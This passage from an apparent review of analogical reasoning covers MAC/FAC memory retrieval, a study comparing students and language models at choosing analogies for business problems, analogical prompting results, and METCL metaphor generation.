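The network's need for so many relations suggests that it relied on single shared relations to match entities. Ten entities have 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 relations to choose from, nearly every relation occurs only once in each group, so one shared relation is enough to identify a pair of counterparts. With 100, many relations occur more than once, and a solver has to consider several together to tell which entities correspond. The network failed in this second case, which is closer to most real analogies, where relations like "causes" and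 "larger than" occur many times.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same signs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2024). They gave them a small puzzle in the prompt, which amounts to this:

```
1 a 2,   1 b 3.     6 a 4,   6 b 7.     1 ~ 6,   3 ~ ?
```

The answer is 7, because 3 is to 1 as 7 is to 6. In later layers, the vectors for counterparts moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is mostly correlational and that stronger tests, such as patching, are needed. The result also depended on the format. The smaller model gave 7 a probability of 74 percent when there were markers around each number, but only 9 percent without them, when it rated 6 as more likely.

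### One partner each

SME doesn't let Fluffy correspond to both Fluffy and Squeaky, while ACME allows both pairings but makes them inhibit each other. None of these studies found either kind of mechanism in a neural network. Attention creates this kind of competition in only one direction. The weights with which one position reads from others add up to 1, so reading more from one means reading less from another. But two positions can both read mostly from the same place, which would give one element two partners.

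The experiments also barely test the constraint. Yang and colleagues' main puzzle has two roles but requires only one item as an answer, and Lee and colleagues' word analogies require only one name. The artificial world tests one counterpart at a time, so a network could give Bob and Cat the same counterpart without contradicting itself in any single answer. Li and Webb also trained networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". By changing an internal marker for the pair, they could make a network answer "friendly" instead. This is good evidence that the network binds each person to an attribute, but it doesn't show what would happen to the network's answers to other questions.

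A patching experiment on a whole mapping could settle this. Given the sentences about Fido, Fluffy and Squeaky, researchers could change the network's activity so that Fido corresponds to Squeaky instead of Fluffy, then ask what Fluffy corresponds to. Fluffy would stop corresponding to Squeaky if the network enforces one-to-one matching, but not if it stores each correspondence separately.

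## Finding and inventing new analogies

The puzzles researchers have used to look inside networks contain both the source and the target, as do nearly all the tests in the earlier sections. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* points out that this removes the need to retrieve a source. In everyday life, people usually start with only a target.

The problem about the doctor and the tumor shows how much a hint helps. In Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's original experiments, about 30 percent of people solved it after hearing the story about the general and the fortress. When they were told to think about the story, 80 to 90 percent did. So most people remembered the story and could apply it, but the problem didn't bring it to mind. In another version, people heard the story as part of a memory task, and only 3 of 15 solved the problem. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) thinks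 that perhaps only one of the three noticed the analogy without prompting, and says that requiring machines to do so is like setting the bar at Olympic heights.

### Many are called but few are chosen

People are much better at judging analogies than at finding them, as studies using the stories about Karla the hawk suggested. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) describes how people read a large set of such stories and, about a week later, wrote down any that came to mind as they read new ones. Surface similarity best predicted which stories they remembered, even though the same people rated surface matches as a poor basis for inferences. Shared causes and other higher-order relations helped retrieval only a little, and the effect was statistically clear in only one of three studies.

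MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen", is a program that retrieves memories in a similar way. SME is fast, but not fast enough to compare a new situation with everything a person remembers. So MAC/FAC uses a crude comparison to narrow down the candidates:

1. Each memory has a *content vector*, which lists how many times each predicate occurs in its description.
2. The program multiplies these counts by the counts for the new situation, predicate by predicate, and adds up the results. It does this for every memory.
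3. It keeps the memory with the highest total and any others within 10 percent of it.
4. SME compares each of these with the new situation in full. The program returns the best match, along with any that score within 10 percent of it.

Suppose that one dog chases another, which hides, and that the program has two memories:

```
new situation:  DOG(Rex)   DOG(Max)
                CAUSE(CHASE(Rex, Max), HIDE(Max))

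two dogs:       DOG(Fido)  DOG(Spot)  LIE-BESIDE(Fido, Spot)

police chase:   OFFICER(Jones)  THIEF(Smith)
                CAUSE(CHASE(Jones, Smith), HIDE(Smith))
```

Only predicates that occur in the new situation can add to the total:

| Predicate | New situation | Two dogs | Police chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CHASE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| HIDE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CAUSE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

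The cutoff is 90 percent of 4, or 3.6, so the police chase never reaches SME. SME would have scored it higher than the memory of the two dogs, because its whole causal chain matches the new situation, while the dog memory shares only two unconnected facts with it. The content vectors miss this difference because they don't record who chased whom or what caused what.

If the program also had a memory of one dog chasing another, that memory would score at least 5 and beat both. If it had no memories of dogs, the police chase would win. Forbus and colleagues wanted to reproduce this pattern. People mostly remember things that are similar in both appearance and relations, often remember things similar only in appearance, and occasionally think of a pure analogy.

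For the same reason, the last step matches attributes as well as relations. If SME matched only relations there, the program would discard the superficially similar memories that people report.

Forbus and colleagues found that MAC/FAC fits the psychological evidence better than ARCS, its closest competitor. Like SME, MAC/FAC depends on the choice of predicates. If the police memory used PURSUE instead of CHASE, its total would drop from 3 to 2.

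A program that forgets the way people do is a good model of human memory but a poor research tool. Some programs that solve problems by adapting old cases file each case under abstract themes and principles. Forbus and colleagues object that if human memory worked this way, people would usually retrieve the best structural match, and they don't. But retrieving that match would be an advantage in a practical tool. If someone had filed the fortress story under a purpose like "destroy something without harming what is around it", a search for ways to do the same to a tumor would find the story, even though rays and soldiers work quite differently.

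The difficulty with indexing is that someone has to classify the descriptions in advance. PHINEAS found a theory of liquids to explain heat only because its index already put the two behaviors in the same class. According to Forbus and colleagues, nobody had yet indexed a large collection of structured descriptions in 1994. By "large" they meant between a thousand and a million descriptions.

### Drones, razors and jet engines

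A search may also turn up several sources, and the most obvious one may be wrong. Suppose a drone maker wants to charge customers by the hour of flight instead of selling the drones. An obvious source is the razor business, where a durable product brings in steady income from blades. But a razor company earns money on the blades, while the drone maker would have to pay for its own spare parts and maintenance. A better source is Rolls-Royce, which has rented out jet engines by the hour and kept responsibility for maintaining them.

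*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) tested how well people and language models choose between sources. Everyone read two stories. One was about destroying a tumor with several weak rays. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be counted. Of the two business problems in the test, the tumor story helps with one about getting supplies to a factory, and the dolphin story helps with one about a trial of a staff training program.

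The 199 people were students at a French business school, and each worked on one problem. Some got a hint that one of the stories could help, but weren't told which one. Eight language models from 2023 to 2025 tried both problems with and without the hint, 16 times under each condition, for 512 runs. GPT-5, which wasn't one of the eight, graded the solutions.

Sen and colleagues also recorded which story each person or model claimed to have used. *Recall* is how often they used a story when it was the right one. For example, without a hint, 3 of the 48 students given the factory problem used the tumor story, so its recall was 3/48, or 6 percent. *Precision* is how often a story was the right one when they used it. Another 4 students used the tumor story on the training problem, where it was wrong, so its precision was 3/7, or 43 percent.

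| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no hint | 6% (tumor), 22% (dolphins) | 43% (tumor), 100% (dolphins) |
| Students, hint | 20–40% | 70–75% |
| Models, no hint | near 0%, except Gemma 3 (100%) | near 0% for most |
| Models, hint | 100%, except Mistral 7B (0%) | up to 90% for reasoning models, lower for most others |

Sen and colleagues conclude that, with a hint, people miss many good analogies but rarely use a bad one, while models miss almost none but use many bad ones. They suggest having models propose analogies and people choose among them.

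The models' perfect recall is not very impressive, because a model that claimed to use both stories every time would also have a recall of 100 percent, with a precision of 50 percent. Sen and colleagues suspect that the models treated the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy. The models also had only two stories to choose from, and had just read both. Without the hint, most of them hardly used either story, so the experiment gives little reason to think that they would be good at searching a large memory.

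The case for leaving the final choice to people isn't strong either. Sen and colleagues didn't test people and models working together, and with a hint the reasoning models matched or came close to the students' precision. With the hint, the models also found the right solution much more often, in 60 to 100 percent of runs, compared with 9 percent of students on the factory problem and 37 percent on the training problem. Models have improved since then, so the trade-off may already have disappeared.

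The most useful finding may be the kinds of mistakes the models made. On the training problem, some responses went from "targeted beams" to "targeted training programs", which is little more than a match between words. The reasoning models' mistakes were more often structural. One example is the argument that because the doctor splits one strong ray into several weak ones, the company should split one training program into a separate program for each department. This is coherent and might well persuade a manager, but it doesn't address the main problem, which is that the trial's results were biased.

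### Asking a model to remind itself

A language model can also supply its own source. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced *analogical prompting*, in which the user instructs a model to recall a few relevant problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the new problem, all in a single response.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to find the probability that both pilots get fish when an airline randomly hands out three steak meals and three fish meals to a crew of six. It first wrote three problems about drawing colored balls or marbles, such as finding the chance of drawing two red balls from a bag of five red and three blue. It solved that one by multiplying 5/8 by 4/7. It then treated the pilots' meals as two draws and correctly multiplied 3/6 by 2/5 to get 1/5.

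The gains were modest, about 4 percentage points on average. On competition math, GPT-3.5 got 37.3 percent right with analogical prompting, compared with 33.9 percent when told to think step by step and 34.9 percent when given five worked examples. On grade-school math the scores, in the same order, were 77.8, 75.8 and 76.7 percent. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

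Yasunaga and colleagues also compared problems the model recalled with similar problems retrieved from a collection. On grade-school math, a strong version of GPT-3 scored 61 percent with recalled problems and 57 percent with retrieved ones. A weaker version did slightly better with retrieved problems. This makes sense, because a model can only recall a useful problem if it has learned it.

But analogy may not explain all of the gains. Yasunaga and colleagues checked 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers by hand. In 15 of the correct ones, the recalled problems were irrelevant or had wrong solutions, so the model evidently didn't need a good source. In 28 of the incorrect ones, the model failed even though the recalled problems were relevant and correctly solved. In 12 of these, the new problem differed too much from the recalled ones, for example because it was harder. In 8, the model followed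 a recalled problem too closely.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to recall random problems instead of relevant ones. Some of these were of the same general type as the new problem, and others were biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model then solved.

| What the model recalled | Grade-school math | Competition math | Five other reasoning tasks |
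|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant problems helped most on the other reasoning tasks, which included logic and word sorting, but worked worst for math. Photosynthesis has nothing to do with arithmetic, so the model's gain from recalling it didn't come from analogy.

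Qin and colleagues think this is because relevant problems are harder, so the model makes more mistakes solving them. In a sample from competition math, it correctly solved 62 percent of its relevant problems and 86 percent of its random math problems. They conclude that the correctness of the recalled solutions matters, not the relevance of the problems.

Their own results suggest a more complicated answer. In a follow-up test, they gave GPT-3.5 the problems it had recalled, but with answers from GPT-4, which were mostly right. On competition math, this raised the score with relevant problems from 37.0 to 44.4 percent, but with random math problems only from 39.2 to 40.0 percent. Relevant problems therefore seemed to help more once their solutions were mostly correct. The gap of about four points could partly be chance, and there was no such gap on grade-school math. Still, it is what we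 would expect if a model can use an analogy but often fails because it gets the source wrong.

Researchers still use the technique. *ReasonLab* (2026) compares it with other prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. It warns that the method of extracting the model's answer matters more for this prompt than for any other, presumably because the response also contains answers to the recalled problems.

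### Is poverty a disease?

Other programs try to produce metaphors. METCL, described in *The Delta of Thought* (Lieto, Pozzato and Zoia, 2025), uses a logic designed for combining everyday concepts. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish is grayish, but a typical pet fish is neither, so a program can't just combine the two lists of properties.

For "poverty is a disease", METCL works as follows:

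1. It looks up typical properties of each concept in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and gives each one a probability. A disease is infectious (0.909) and an illness (0.904). Poverty is a financial condition (0.865) and undesirable (0.833).
2. It considers different selections of these properties, starting with the most probable, and rejects any that contradict themselves.
3. The target, poverty, is the dominant concept, and the source, disease, modifies it.
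4. The result is a list of properties for a new concept, "poverty-disease", which includes being infectious, an illness and a financial condition.

"Infectious" is a good choice if the speaker means that poverty spreads. But the list doesn't specify what corresponds to the patient, the doctor or the cure. Donvito and Lieto explain that METCL treats a metaphor as putting the target in a category, so it doesn't use the one-to-one constraint, parallel connectivity or systematicity. METCL also couldn't have found the channels in the analogy between a paintbrush and a pump unless its database already listed them as a property of paintbrushes or pumps.

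Lieto and colleagues asked 70 people, mainly researchers and students, to rate from 1 to 10 how well the properties in these lists helped make sense of the metaphor. The average rating across 630 metaphors was 5.99. They take this to mean that people generally accepted the results, but the average is hard to interpret because they didn't also ask people to rate lists written by a person or a language model, or lists of properties picked at random.

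The ratings don't measure novelty, and they couldn't have shown much of it because the metaphors came from existing collections. METCL needs someone to supply both the source and the target, so it invents only a description of the metaphor. It produced one for 441 of 448 sentences in one collection, but for only 459 of 831 in another, partly because many of those sentences didn't name both concepts. Lieto and colleagues don't report how many of the descriptions were wrong.

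Language models can supply the source as well. Jeongyeon Kim and colleagues built a system called Metaphorian on top of GPT-3 to help science writers develop extended metaphors. According to Donvito and Lieto, with the right prompts it could produce metaphors that carried suitable properties from one domain to another. But Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the model was selecting those properties for the comparison or repeating combinations common in its training data. This makes novelty hard to judge, since a metaphor that is new to the writer may appear many times in that data.

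An explanatory metaphor can also mislead if its parts don't correspond to those of the thing it explains. Donvito and Lieto cite a test of more than 400 scientific analogies in which the wrong answers were confusingly similar to the right ones. GPT-4 and related models often chose answers with the wrong structure. Models that make such mistakes when choosing an analogy would probably also make them when writing one, though later models may do better.

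### Borrowing a method from another field

The most valuable analogies in research may be those that bring a method from one field into another. No machine in the examples so far solved an open research problem this way. PHINEAS only rediscovered an explanation that people already had, and the problems that models recall in analogical prompting tend to be close to the target, such as a problem about balls in a bag recalled to help solve one about meals on a plane.

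We can credit a machine with such a result only if we know who noticed the analogy, and the finished proof or design usually won't show this. The prompts matter a great deal, as the hint in the strategy experiment did. A researcher who mentions that a problem looks like one in fluid dynamics gives an even stronger hint, because it also names the source. The machine might then do all the mapping, and do it very well, without having found the analogy.

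The machine's own explanation doesn't establish that an analogy led to the solution either, because the machine could have reached it in some other way and identified the resemblance afterwards. A complete record of the prompts and the work would be better evidence if it showed that the machine brought up the other field before it had a solution and that nobody had suggested that field.
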